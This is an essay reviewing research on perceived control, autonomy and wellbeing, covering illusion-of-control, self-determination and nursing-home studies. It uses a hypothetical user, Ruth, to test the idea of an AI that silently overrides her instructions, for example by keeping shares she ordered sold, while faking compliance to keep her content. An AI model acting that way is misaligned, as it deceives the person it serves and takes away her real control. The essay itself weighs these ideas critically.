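Explaining how outcomes come about may not help much. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) reports two experiments in which people judged whether a treatment had an effect. The researchers told half of them that chance alone had determined which patients got the treatment, but this half was no less prone to see an effect that was not there.

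Early success can also mislead people. Langer and Jane Roth had students predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was told they were right exactly half the time. Students whose correct guesses came mostly at the start overestimated how many they had got right and expected to do better in future. About 40 percent of participants thought they would improve with practice. FORRT's replication database entry, *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, lists two later attempts, one successful but with a smaller effect and one with mixed results. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025) reports that people who firmly believed a coin was fair still adjusted their expectations to how well their earlier guesses had gone.

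Under silent override, Ruth would meet nearly all of these conditions. She gives instructions often, the system usually gets her good results, and she rarely withholds an instruction to see what happens without it. So the system might need to do little to maintain her sense of control, even without fake bank statements.

Cramer and colleagues' own experiment suggests that a longer list of options can also hide a lack of control. They told about 500 students that they would do a boring task for either 2 or 20 minutes, depending on which letter they picked. Students who picked between two different letters, without knowing which meant the short task, rated their control at about 26 percent on average. Students with two identical letters, whose pick could not matter, rated it at about 7 percent, which fits Langlois and colleagues' finding that people recognize an empty choice. But students with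 three, four or five identical letters gave average ratings between about 18 and 24 percent, and with that many letters, ratings did not differ reliably between students whose pick mattered and those whose pick did not. Ratings did not simply rise with the number of letters, so the higher averages may reflect confusion about the task more than an effect of having many options.

Having power over others also seems to produce a false sense of control. In *Illusory Control*, Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues (2009) made some participants feel powerful, in one experiment by assigning them to be managers and others to be subordinates. Those with power felt they could control outcomes that were beyond their reach. This false sense of control helped to explain why they were also more optimistic, had higher self-esteem and were readier to act. A fourth experiment ruled out good mood as the explanation.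 A person whose AI system appears to carry out every instruction is in a position rather like a manager's, and may come to feel in control of things that neither she nor the system can affect.

### Positive illusions and depressive realism

In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that illusions like these are good for people. They claimed that most people see themselves in unrealistically positive terms, overestimate their control over events and expect a better future than is statistically likely. In their view these positive illusions help people cope with uncertainty and keep up their self-esteem. If they are right, a system that corrected all of Ruth's beliefs about her control might make her worse off.

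The argument has had critics since the 1990s. Knee and Zuckerman (1998) objected to Taylor and Brown's definition of mental health and presented evidence that self-determined people are less prone to such illusions. Todor (2020) tested for the predicted link in *Illusory Control and Well-Being in a Non-Clinical Sample*. She asked 327 Romanian students how controllable various events were and how well they were doing, and found no significant correlation.

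Her study is weak evidence against Taylor and Brown, because her questionnaire may not measure illusions. For example, 71 percent of the students rated becoming an alcoholic as completely controllable. That is an exaggeration, but people do have some influence over how much they drink. A student who gives high ratings may just be careful about her drinking and her friendships, and be right that this makes a difference.

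In Alloy and Abramson's button task, students without depression tended to overestimate their control when the button did nothing, while depressed students judged it more accurately. Psychologists named this "depressive realism". The finding seemed to support Taylor and Brown, because it suggests that people may need some false sense of control to stay well.

Later work makes it hard to believe that depressed people judge their control more accurately. Dykman and colleagues (1989) found that depressed people also thought they had no control when they did. A pessimist who always answers "none" will be right whenever there is no control, without being any better at judging it. Msetfi and colleagues (2005, 2007) found that people without depression overestimated their control only when the gaps between trials were long enough, perhaps because they took more of the situation into account. *Sadder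 ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered replication with about 380 people, found no relation between depressive symptoms and how much people overestimated their control. So mental health does not seem to depend on overestimating control in these tasks.

The best recent evidence for a benefit comes from the shock and noise experiment by Meier and colleagues. In the group with a steady, moderate sense of control, 31 of 52 people had no real control. In the group whose sense of control rose, 21 of 28 people had real control. The two groups did equally well on every measure of how they felt. Meier and colleagues suggest that a slightly exaggerated sense of control may help people cope with stress, but they did not assign felt control at random.

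### What false control costs

Langer's ticket holders turned down better odds, and people make similar mistakes when more is at stake. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003) asked traders at investment banks in London to raise a moving line on a screen using three keys, which they were told might have some effect. The keys did nothing. Traders who thought they had done well scored lower on analysis and risk management, contributed less to profits and earned less. Overestimating their control may have made them worse traders, but less able traders may also have been worse at noticing that the keys did nothing.

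Gambling companies profit from the same tendency. Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a button that stops the reels. The machine determines the result as soon as the reels start to spin, so the button cannot change it, but players who press it and win often feel that they caused the win. False beliefs about control are more common among people with gambling problems, and are associated with stronger cravings and greater motivation to continue after losses. These beliefs are also hard to correct. When one university statistics course taught students the mathematics of gambling, they did better on the exam but gambled just as much.

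These costs arise because people act on false beliefs about their control. They would matter much less if a welfare-maximizing AI silently overrode bad decisions. If Ruth insisted on keeping the worse lottery ticket, the AI would swap it for the better one without telling her. Evidence that a false sense of control leads to bad decisions is therefore a good reason to stop casinos from encouraging it, but it applies less strongly to a competent AI. The AI would still have to deal with whatever Ruth did without its involvement. She might give her son investment advice based on results she had no part in.

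Self-blame is harder to avoid. Todor notes that people who think a harmonious relationship is entirely up to them may feel guilty and helpless if it ends, as the revised theory of learned helplessness would predict. No system can guarantee good outcomes. Suppose Ruth chooses one of two treatments, the system secretly gives her the other, and she stays ill. She may then blame herself for a choice the system never carried out. Under open management, she would at least know the choice was not hers.

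### Placebo buttons

Many people use devices that give them a false sense of control. CNN's *Illusion of control* reports on "placebo buttons" that do nothing when pressed, such as those at some pedestrian crossings and the "close door" buttons in some elevators. Langer told CNN that these buttons do have a psychological effect. An elevator's designers may mean no harm, and a passenger who feels a little less impatient has lost nothing.

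But pressing a button doesn't prove that a person believes it works. Clark and Wohl suggest that most people who are late for a meeting will press the "close door" button repeatedly even when they know it is disconnected. These people may just want something to do while they wait.

People who mistakenly believe they control an interface can feel as much control as people who do control it. Hobbs and colleagues (2010) put college students in a virtual elevator of the kind used to treat fear of heights. Students who only thought they could control the elevator reported as much control as those who could. Students who believed they had no control reported little.

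People keep believing in placebo buttons because they rarely notice them fail. The elevator door always closes within a few seconds, so pressing the button always seems to work. If the button in the noise experiment had been disconnected, the first person to press it in earnest would have found out at once, probably when the noise had become unbearable. A false power to reverse the system's decisions has the same weakness. Ruth might go years without using it and be calmer for thinking she had it, but she would try it when she was most unhappy with what the system was doing. To keep the secret, the system would then have to either obey her, which would make the power real, or fake the result.

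Meier and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what happens when people repeatedly test control they only appear to have. Participants had to find the right keys by trial and error, and those without real control had 45 trials, or about ten minutes, to notice that no key worked. Just over half of them felt little control throughout, but the researchers had adjusted the timing to give the deception away, which a deceptive system would not do.

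The experiments in which a false belief in control helped people were all short. Geer and colleagues' deception lasted half a session, and Meier and colleagues' task took minutes. Langer's more involved ticket holders stayed confident for several days, but she measured what they did with their tickets, not whether they felt better. False beliefs about control can survive many losses. When regular gamblers in experiments said their thoughts aloud while playing, most of what they said about the game was mistaken. Such beliefs survive partly because chance wins seem to confirm them. A system that managed Ruth's life well could provide such confirmation far more often than a slot machine does, and no experiment has tested whether a false belief sustained that way would keep benefiting her for years.

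## Autonomy as a basic psychological need

A gambler who feels sure that his button stops the reels, but feels unable to leave the machine, has a strong sense of control and little autonomy. Self-determination theory is an attempt to explain when people act willingly or under pressure, and how this affects their lives. If wellbeing depends on willingness rather than control, Ruth might do well with very little control, as long as she is happy to leave things to the system.

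### What makes something a need

Deci and Ryan (2000) argue in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* that autonomy is one of three innate psychological needs, all of which are necessary for psychological growth and wellbeing. The other two are competence, the need to feel effective, and relatedness, the need for care and connection with other people.

People can want something without needing it. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) point out that people may badly want to buy something and be no better off once they have it. Their 2023 chapter, *Basic Psychological Needs Theory*, sets out nine criteria for a need. The theory's boldest claim is that the three needs are universal. According to Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, the theory predicts that people of every age and culture benefit from autonomy, even if they don't value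 or want it.

If that is right, a welfare-maximizing AI could not make up for Ruth's lost autonomy with a warmer house or rely on her saying that she doesn't mind. But the evidence for the claim is mostly averages. People with more autonomy could be happier on average even if some people lived very well with hardly any. To show that autonomy is necessary, researchers would have to look for such people and fail to find them.

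The theory also distinguishes unmet needs from frustrated ones. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)‑Being for K‑12 Youth*, explain that an unmet need may only mean fewer benefits, whereas a frustrated need can do harm. If the system openly manages Ruth's money and she has little to do with it, her need for autonomy may go unmet in that part of her life. If she objects to a decision and the system goes ahead anyway, it frustrates that need, and the theory predicts more distress.

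### Reasons for taking a walk

The theory sorts motivation by how willingly a person acts. Suppose Ruth's doctor has advised her to walk for half an hour a day.

| Type of motivation | Ruth's reason |
|---|---|
| Amotivation | She sees no point in walking, so she rarely goes |
| External | Her insurer charges her less if she walks |
| Introjected | She feels ashamed of herself if she stays in |
| Identified | She thinks her health is worth the effort |
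| Integrated | Walking fits the rest of her life and values |
| Intrinsic | She enjoys it |

External and introjected motivation count as controlled, while identified, integrated and intrinsic motivation count as autonomous. Deci and Ryan (2008) maintain that the type of motivation generally matters more than the amount. The order of the types has good support. Ryan and colleagues describe a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) covering 486 samples and more than 200,000 people. Types next to each other on the scale tended to correlate more strongly than distant ones, although the data could not separate integrated from identified motivation.

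The walk helps Ruth's blood pressure equally whether she does it out of shame or because she enjoys it. Her real control over her blood pressure is therefore the same in both cases, and only her autonomy differs.

Ruth can therefore be autonomous when she walks on her doctor's advice, as with her tablets, and she can lack autonomy when she chooses alone. Suppose she spends every weekend weeding her late husband's vegetable patch. Nobody has asked her to, and she could stop at any time, but she would feel guilty if she did. She makes the choice independently and can carry it out fully, but she lacks autonomy because she acts out of guilt.

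Ryan and colleagues report an unpublished meta-analysis by Bradshaw and others, covering 92,634 people, in which children whose parents supported their autonomy had higher wellbeing (r = 0.28). Studies that mixed up autonomy with independence found a similar average effect, but with much more uncertainty. Ryan and colleagues take this to mean that supporting autonomy helps children more reliably than encouraging independence does. That may be true, but the greater uncertainty could also be because fewer studies mixed up the two.

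### Paying people to solve puzzles

In 1971 Deci published an experiment in which 24 students worked on Soma, a puzzle whose blocks fit together into many shapes. Each student came to three sessions. In the second, half the students earned a dollar for every puzzle they solved. During each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could carry on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing. In the third session, when the payments had stopped, the students who had earned money spent less of this free time on the puzzle than they had in the first. The unpaid students spent slightly more.

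Deci and Ryan argue that payment can make people feel they are acting for the money, so they lose interest when it stops. This can happen without any loss of control. The paid students had more real control than the others in one respect, because they could earn a dollar by solving a puzzle.

Behaviorists, who explain behavior by its rewards and punishments, found the result hard to accept. Ryan and colleagues recount the dispute that followed. Three meta-analyses between 1988 and 1995 found that rewards reduced people's later interest in a task. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce found no meaningful reduction and called for "abandoning cognitive evaluation theory", the part of self-determination theory that deals with rewards. Robert Eisenberger and Cameron republished largely the same analysis in 1996 and called the effect a myth.

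Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner went back to the original studies in 1999. They reported that Eisenberger and Cameron had left out results, put some experiments in the wrong category and recorded some numbers incorrectly. They corrected these errors, added studies that the earlier analysis had left out, and got the following results for how people behaved once the rewards had stopped:

| Reward | Effect on intrinsic motivation (r) |
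|---|---|
| Praise and other positive feedback | 0.16 |
| Tangible, unexpected | 0.00 |
| Tangible, expected, whatever the person does | −0.07 (not statistically significant) |
| Tangible, for working on the task | −0.20 |
| Tangible, for finishing the task | −0.18 |
| Tangible, for doing the task well | −0.14 |

For tangible rewards overall, the correlation between being rewarded and interest was −0.17, equivalent to a standardized difference of about 0.35. With a difference of that size, roughly 63 percent of unrewarded people would show more interest than the average rewarded person.

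According to Ryan and colleagues, Eisenberger's side continued to reject the theory but did not dispute the errors. Two of the theory's founders, including Ryan, carried out the 1999 analysis, so we should treat this account with some caution. But the pattern in the table matches their theory's prediction that a reward does the most damage when people expect it and have to do something to get it.

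So if an AI system paid Ruth to walk, she might walk less after the payments stopped than she did before they began. But the experiments measured interest in a task, so they don't show that the rewards made anyone's life worse.

### Choosing the color of the pen

If choice makes people feel more autonomous, it should increase their intrinsic motivation. In 2008 Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson combined 41 studies on the effects of giving people a choice. Ryan and colleagues report that choice increased intrinsic motivation (r = 0.15) and effort (r = 0.11) in this analysis, but had a very small effect on later learning (r = 0.05).

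The most effective choices, such as which color of pen to use or what music to play while exercising, made no difference to the task itself. Choices had smaller effects when they took a lot of effort to make, as they did when the consequences were important. Rewards also weakened the effect of choice.

These results could encourage a welfare-maximizing AI to let Ruth pick the color of her bank card while it picks her investments. Patall and her colleagues suggest that trivial choices let people express who they were. Ryan and colleagues find this plausible but admit that their theory doesn't explain why such choices worked best. The result also concerns how much people wanted to do a task, often a school exercise. People might care about consequential decisions for reasons other than enjoying them. Few enjoy choosing between two cancer treatments, for example, but many would be upset to find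 that someone had chosen for them.

The results also don't show that false choices work. Someone who chooses a blue pen presumably gets to write with it, so her choice is trivial but real. In Klusowski and colleagues' experiment, choosing among identical chocolates did not make people more satisfied.

### How closely autonomy goes with wellbeing

Most of the evidence on wellbeing comes from questionnaires. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) combined 881 samples totaling 443,556 people. It looked mainly at autonomy support, meaning what other people do to help someone act willingly, such as offering choices, explaining the reasons for a request and avoiding threats. The table combines some of its results with others that Ryan and colleagues collected.

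| People studied | Measure of autonomy | Measure of wellbeing | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and students, 16 studies | Feeling autonomous | Positive emotion | 0.39 |
| Older people, 17 studies | Feeling autonomous | Depression | −0.27 |
| East Asian and Western samples, almost 13,000 people | Feeling or acting autonomous | Subjective wellbeing | 0.46 |
| 44 samples, 17,083 people | Support from others | Life satisfaction | 0.42 |
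| 52 samples, 17,214 people | Support from others | Negative emotion | −0.24 |

These correlations are large by psychology's standards. At r = 0.42, differences in support account for about 18 percent of the variation in life satisfaction. Slemp and colleagues adjusted the raw correlations upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

Vite and colleagues found the same general pattern in 90 reports on schoolchildren. Children who felt more autonomous had higher wellbeing, and those whose need for autonomy was frustrated had lower wellbeing. There were exceptions, including a study of Australian pupils in which those who felt more autonomous reported slightly more negative emotion.

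Autonomy does not stand out from the other two needs, relatedness and competence. Slemp and colleagues found that life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.50 with support for relatedness and 0.46 with support for competence, although these estimates came from only six and three samples, respectively. People who get a lot of support for one need tend to get support for the others too, so some of the apparent benefit of autonomy may come from having kind people around. An AI system could be kind to someone without letting them decide anything.

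### Problems with the evidence

Questionnaires about autonomy partly measure wellbeing. One widely used questionnaire includes an item on whether people have been doing what really interests them. Since loss of interest is a symptom of depression, a depressed person will probably give a low rating even if she is as free as before. Ryan and colleagues accept that overlapping content can affect the size of correlations, but that does not show how much of a correlation of 0.4 would remain without the overlap.

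As in surveys of perceived control, the same person usually answers both sets of questions, which may inflate the correlations. Slemp and colleagues' data on performance give a rough idea of how much. Autonomy support had a correlation of 0.28 with performance when people rated themselves, 0.20 when performance was measured objectively, such as by test scores, and 0.18 when someone else rated them. If self-reports inflate the wellbeing results to a similar degree, the true links are perhaps a third weaker. This is only a guess, because feelings are harder to check than exam results.

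Slemp and colleagues also found that the correlation between receiving autonomy support and feeling autonomous fell by about 0.014 for each month between the two measurements. If the decline is steady, a gap of a year would lower their overall correlation from 0.57 to about 0.40, which is still substantial. Part of the higher figure may come from people being in a good mood when they answered both questionnaires.

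The biggest problem is that the direction of cause is unclear. Managers may treat happy employees better, and parents may find it easier to trust a cheerful child. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the meta-analyses rely on data from a single point in time. In one of their examples, people with more controlled motivation behaved somewhat more antisocially when researchers measured both at once (r = 0.16), but studies that followed people over time found no effect.

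Effects are smaller in experiments. A 2020 meta-analysis combined 65 tests of health programs based on the theory, all from randomized trials. On average, the programs slightly changed behaviors including exercise, diet and smoking (r = 0.11). Another meta-analysis, of 73 studies, found small improvements in physical and psychological health by the end of the programs. We can't compare these numbers directly with the correlations above, because changing people's habits is harder than asking how they feel. The programs also combined several techniques, so autonomy may not explain all of the improvement.

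Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) argue that the theory draws on many forms of evidence and does not depend on any single study. The evidence is not all correlational, since the reward and choice studies were experiments and the health programs were tested in randomized trials. Slemp and colleagues also checked whether unpublished studies could have distorted their results. The answer varied by method, but when they combined the methods, the likely distortion was negligible for about 90 percent of the estimates.

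Still, the experiments mostly show that rewards and choices affect people's interest in a task over a short period, while the correlations show that people who feel autonomous tend to be happier. A direct test of the claim that matters for Ruth would give some people more autonomy than others for years, keep everything else the same, and compare how their lives went.

Some of the theory's predictions are also hard to test because they depend on how a person interprets an event. For example, the theory suggests that both negative feedback and a lack of feedback can reduce motivation. A meta-analysis found no significant difference between negative feedback and neutral or no feedback, but results varied widely. Ryan and colleagues suggest that silence could feel like neglect to one person and like trust to another. They may be right, but this result gives the theory little support if the theory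 could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

### What the theory would let an AI decide

Deci and Ryan define autonomous motivation by a person's sense of volition and choice. Their theory is therefore fairly compatible with delegation, and even with open management if Ruth agrees with the arrangement and doesn't merely put up with it.

Silent override is harder to assess with this theory. In Slemp and colleagues' model, how other people treat someone affects how far her needs are satisfied, which in turn affects her wellbeing. If only Ruth's experience matters in the end, a system that convincingly pretends to follow her instructions would do her as much good as one that follows them.

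The theorists have some grounds for resisting this conclusion. They think that whether people's needs are met depends on how others actually treat them, so a system that ignores Ruth's instructions only appears to support her autonomy. Ryan and colleagues also describe the most autonomous form of extrinsic motivation as open to new information and revision. Ruth endorses a sale that never took place, and she probably wouldn't if she learned that the system had kept her shares. But these objections concern what counts as autonomy, and they don't show that Ruth would be less happy while she remained deceived.

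The need for competence gives an AI a more practical reason to leave people some real control. *Pathways to Student Motivation* (Bureau, Howard and colleagues, 2021) describes competent students as confident that their actions shape their experience at school, which is close to a sense of control. In its data from 79,079 students, competence predicted autonomous motivation better than autonomy itself did. In the 17 studies of older people, competence was also more strongly linked to lower depression than autonomy was (r = −0.37 versus −0.27).

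Ruth could therefore delegate willingly and still lose occasions to feel effective. She might lose little by handing over her investments if she still cooks for friends and keeps her choir's accounts. If she handed over everything she was good at, she might have few such occasions left, even if she endorsed every decision the system made. The system could try to fake these occasions too, for example by praising her for results it had produced itself. That would deceive her about her abilities as well as her choices, and she could discover the truth whenever she tried to do something without its help.

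## Giving nursing-home residents more control

In most nursing homes, staff decide when residents get up, eat and wash. Researchers can give some of these decisions back to residents and see how they are doing months later, which isn't possible in a laboratory session. Ellen Langer, who also ran the lottery experiments, and Judith Rodin tried this at Arden House, a nursing home in Connecticut. Their paper, *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), suggested that residents are frail partly because they make almost no decisions, and that some of this decline might be reversible.

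### The two talks

The home's administrator called a meeting on each of two floors. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves and should decide how to arrange their rooms, how to spend their time and where to see their friends. The administrator also told them to speak up if they wanted something changed. On the second floor, the administrator told residents that the staff were responsible for making them happy.

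Every resident got a small plant. Fourth-floor residents picked their own and looked after it. On the second floor, staff handed out the plants and nurses watered them. The home was also about to show a film on two evenings. Fourth-floor residents could choose which evening to attend, if either, while staff told second-floor residents that they would be assigned one.

Three weeks later, the fourth-floor group had improved more than the second-floor group in alertness, active participation and general wellbeing. Langer and Rodin judged that 93 percent of the fourth-floor group had improved overall, while 71 percent of the second-floor group had become more debilitated. Ten fourth-floor residents and one second-floor resident entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar.

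The change in happiness was smaller. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, reports that average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, on a scale with a maximum of 8. The changes on the two floors differed by about half a point. Only 45 people, roughly half of those in the experiment, gave these ratings, and those who didn't answer may have felt differently.

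### How much real control changed

The two talks were more alike than most summaries suggest. The administrator told both floors that many residents did not realize what was available to them. Residents of both floors could visit people on other floors, but the administrator described this to the second floor as something the home permitted and to the fourth floor as a decision they ought to be making. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) describes the experiment as giving residents control over where they would meet guests, but residents on both floors already had places to see visitors.

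Residents on the fourth floor did get some new options. They chose and cared for a plant, picked their film evening, which the home normally assigned, and gave their opinion on how staff should handle complaints. These options gave them some real control, since their plants would probably die if they ignored them, while plants on the second floor would be watered anyway. But the new options were minor, and most of the talk was about control that residents already had.

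So the experiment probably changed residents' sense of control much more than their real control. But what the administrator told the fourth floor was largely true, so this wasn't an experiment on false control. If Ruth had forgotten that she could overrule her AI system, a reminder might help her in the same way. We can't tell from the result whether the reminder would help if it were a lie.

It is also unclear whether the talk, the plant or the film helped. To find out, researchers would need to give the talk and the new options to separate groups. Two later experiments again gave both to the same group. World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes 40 residents of an Ohio nursing home. One group heard a talk about making their own decisions and took charge of a bird feeder at their window, a second heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility, and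 a third was a control group. In *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents got both a message about responsibility and opportunities to exercise control, and 14 others heard about the home's commitment to caring for them.

### The deaths and the correction

Rodin and Langer followed up after 18 months and published the results in 1977. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor group better. Of its 47 members, 7 had died, compared with 13 of 44 on the second floor.

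The paper reported a z of 3.14 for this difference. A z-score is a difference divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much such a difference varies by chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if z is above 1.96. If the treatment had no effect, a z of 3.14 or more in either direction would come up about twice in 1,000 experiments. But the calculation was wrong. A correction published a year later, which Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*, changed z to 1.73 and described the outcome as "only marginally significant".

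Anyone can check this from the death counts:

- The death rates were 7/47 = 0.149 on the fourth floor and 13/44 = 0.295 on the second, a difference of 0.147 before rounding.
- Across both floors, 20 of 91 residents died, a rate of 0.220.
- The standard error is √(0.220 × 0.780 × (1/47 + 1/44)) = 0.087.
- So z = 0.147 / 0.087 = 1.69.

A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9 times in 100. Christopher Green got an equivalent result with a chi-square test in a 2014 email discussion among psychology teachers, though his colleague McKelvie still considered the experiment's design respectable. The corrected 1.73 differs slightly from 1.69 because Rodin and Langer transformed the death rates before comparing them, a method that gives 1.73 with the rates rounded to 15 and 30 percent.

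The experiment was too small to distinguish a large reduction in mortality from no effect. With so few deaths, the data are compatible with a death rate 32 percentage points lower on the fourth floor, and also with one 2 points higher. Hall therefore goes too far in concluding that the treatment had no true effect on mortality.

The correction has had little influence. The psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the study and six of the correction, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes. Coyne also thinks caring for plants or pets could improve residents' health by changing what they do. A resident who gets up to water a plant gets some exercise, whether or not she feels more in control.

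### Why two floors are not 91 people

The calculation above treats the residents as though each had been individually assigned to a talk at random. In fact, Langer and Rodin selected two floors with similar residents and drew lots once to decide which floor would hear which talk. They assigned whole floors because neighbors who heard different talks might have compared them.

The floors may have differed in other ways. Hall suggests that fitter people might live higher up because they can manage the stairs, or that one floor might have more sunshine or better staff. An outbreak of flu during the 18 months might also have hit one floor harder. If Langer and Rodin had randomized individuals, both groups would have included people from both floors, and such differences would have tended to balance out. Because a single draw assigned whole floors, any difference between the floors was also a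 difference between the groups. If the fourth floor was going to have fewer deaths whatever its residents were told, it still had a one in two chance of getting the talk about responsibility.

Statisticians can allow for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people on each floor and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the floor itself. If ρ were only 0.05, with about 45 people per floor, the divisor would be about 3.2, and the 91 residents would provide as much information as 28 people randomized individually. The z for deaths would then drop to about 0.9. But nobody can estimate ρ from this experiment, because each talk went to only one floor, so the effect of the talk can't be separated from the effect of the floor.

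The three-week results are somewhat less vulnerable because Langer and Rodin compared each resident's ratings with the same resident's earlier ratings. This removes differences that existed at the start, but not those that arose during the three weeks, such as a change in how staff on one floor treated people.

### Student visitors

In another experiment, published in 1976, Richard Schulz randomly assigned about 40 retirement-home residents individually to four groups. College students visited three of the groups over two months. Residents in the first group decided when their student would come and how long the visit would last. Those in the second got a matching schedule of visits and knew about each one in advance, but had no say over it. The third group got unannounced visits, and the fourth got none.

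| Group | Set the visits | Knew when to expect them | During the program | After it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled visits | Yes | Yes | Did better | Declined sharply |
| Predictable visits | No | Yes | Did better | Declined sharply |
| Unannounced visits | No | No | Little or no benefit | Roughly stable |
| No visits | – | – | Comparison group | Roughly stable |

The residents who controlled the visits did no better than those who only knew when to expect them. Control may have helped only by making the visits predictable, and Ruth could have that benefit under open management too. But with only about ten people in each group, Schulz could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a moderate extra benefit from control.

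Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for three and a half years after the visits ended and published the results in 1978. The two groups that had benefited declined sharply. The loss of company alone can't explain this, because the group with unannounced visits also stopped seeing the students and did not decline in the same way. The two groups that declined had lost visits they could plan for and look forward to, which may have been harder to give up. With groups this small, a few serious illnesses could also have produced much of the pattern.

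In the animal research, early control protected rats from later shocks they couldn't stop. Those rats had learned to stop something painful, while Schulz's residents had been arranging pleasant visits, which may explain why the results differ. Baratta and colleagues suggest that pleasant events do not build resistance to adversity, which would fit Schulz's result.

Schulz and Hanusa tried to explain why their residents declined while Langer and Rodin's seemed to keep their gains. They suggested that the administrator's talk at Arden House had encouraged residents to credit good outcomes to their own ability to run their lives, an internal and stable cause, whereas the students' visits depended on a program that outsiders ran and could end. A simpler possible explanation is that nobody took back the plants at Arden House or told residents there that they were no longer responsible for themselves,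 so they lost less than the residents whose visits ended.

Giving people control for a limited time may therefore be risky. Suppose a welfare-maximizing AI let Ruth manage her money for a year to see whether it made her happier, and then took over again. She might end up worse off than if she had never had control, and nobody could tell this from her good mood during the year. The same finding could be a reason not to give control to people who will inevitably lose it, such as those in the early stages of dementia. But residents who could predict visits without controlling them declined too, so the problem may be losing something good that one has come to rely on, whether or not it involves control.

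### Newer evidence

Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, combined 18 studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between residents' autonomy and their wellbeing. Residents who felt more controlled by others tended to have lower wellbeing (r = −0.16). The review covers 2,668 residents, but some were in interview studies, so the correlations are based on fewer people.

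In this analysis, "autonomy" includes feeling respected, enjoying one's activities and even feeling close to other people, so a resident might score well on it without making many decisions.

Poor health could also produce part of the correlation, since it makes people unhappy and limits what they can decide. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* (Moilanen, Kangasniemi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 46 studies, many of them surveys or interviews. In one survey of 391 Belgian residents, those who could manage daily activities alone had more autonomy, and those with depressive feelings had less. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that their pooled results cannot show cause.

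Some homes have given residents far more real control than Langer and Rodin did. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (Dannefer, Kelley and Okunade, 2026) describes an American home where residents could decide when to get up and what to have for breakfast, and could make it themselves. Deaths fell dramatically after the changes, and so did infections and falls. But the home also stopped moving residents to other units when their needs changed, which might protect frail people whether or not they feel in control. And without similar homes that didn't change for comparison, we can't rule out that newer residents were healthier or that medical care had improved.

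Randomized trials provide better evidence of cause, but Bradshaw and colleagues found only two, which were too different to combine. One program built around autonomy reduced residents' anxiety and the other increased their physical activity.

A Danish trial shows how to avoid the problem of the two floors. In *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, Andresen and Puggaard (2008) planned to draw lots among residents within each of nine homes. One group got a 12-week program of activities based on their own wishes, and the other got their usual care and a similar program later. The testers did not know which group each resident was in. Moilanen and colleagues report the finding that individualized support can enable autonomy.

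A trial like this can support a causal claim about the program as a whole, but not about control specifically, because the first group also got extra activities and attention. The trial had only 50 participants, though the researchers had wanted at least 120, and its autonomy test measured how much say residents felt they had rather than how well their lives were going. To find out whether control affects survival, researchers would need to randomize many homes, offer the same activities in all of them, and let residents choose in only half.

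### When helpers take over

Dannefer and colleagues describe Janet Gelein, a nurse practitioner doing research in a well-run American nursing home. While feeding a resident called Emily, Gelein began to wonder whether Emily needed the help. She guided Emily's hand to the spoon a few times, then put a dish of pudding in front of her, and Emily ate all of it by herself. When Gelein told the staff, they said they already knew Emily could feed herself but didn't have time to let her.

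Staff who help nursing-home residents with everything can make them more dependent. Margaret Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl found that caregivers often treat older people as dependent even when they aren't. People who never practice a skill may lose it. An AI system would have time to let a resident feed herself, but it might still feed her because that would be cleaner and carry less risk of choking, unless it gave enough weight to what she would lose by not doing it herself.

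In a survey of 560 German residents that Moilanen and colleagues summarize, people also chose when to take an active part in decisions and when to leave them to others. This is close to revocable delegation, so a good helper can't follow a fixed rule about who needs feeding. Someone who can hold a spoon may be tired one evening and prefer help.

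## Sense of control and survival in later life

Only 20 residents died in Langer and Rodin's nursing-home experiment, too few to show whether control prolongs life. Cohort studies, in which researchers survey large groups and then follow them for years, can include thousands of deaths. But the researchers don't change how much control people have, so a link between control and survival could mean that a sense of control keeps people alive or that healthy people feel more in control.

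### Mastery and constraints

The questionnaires in these studies share many of their statements. Some statements measure mastery, or how capable people feel, such as "I can do just about anything I really set my mind to". Others measure perceived constraints, such as "What happens in my life is often beyond my control". In the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50, people rate ten statements from 1 to 6. Researchers can reverse the ratings for constraints and add up all ten, so that a higher total means a stronger sense of control, up to a maximum of 60. They later use reports from relatives and a national register of deaths to find out who has died.

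One of the mastery statements is "I can do the things that I want to do". A woman whose arthritis keeps her indoors would correctly disagree with it. The questionnaire therefore partly measures health, so its scores would have some link with survival even if feeling in control had no effect on the body.

### What the main studies found

*Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed participants in the Health and Retirement Study for up to 12 years and adjusted for education, smoking, exercise, self-rated health and several other factors. *Control beliefs and risk for 4-year mortality in older adults* (Duan-Porter, Hastings and colleagues, 2017) used the same survey but adjusted for 12 established predictors of death, including age, heart failure, cancer and difficulty walking several blocks.

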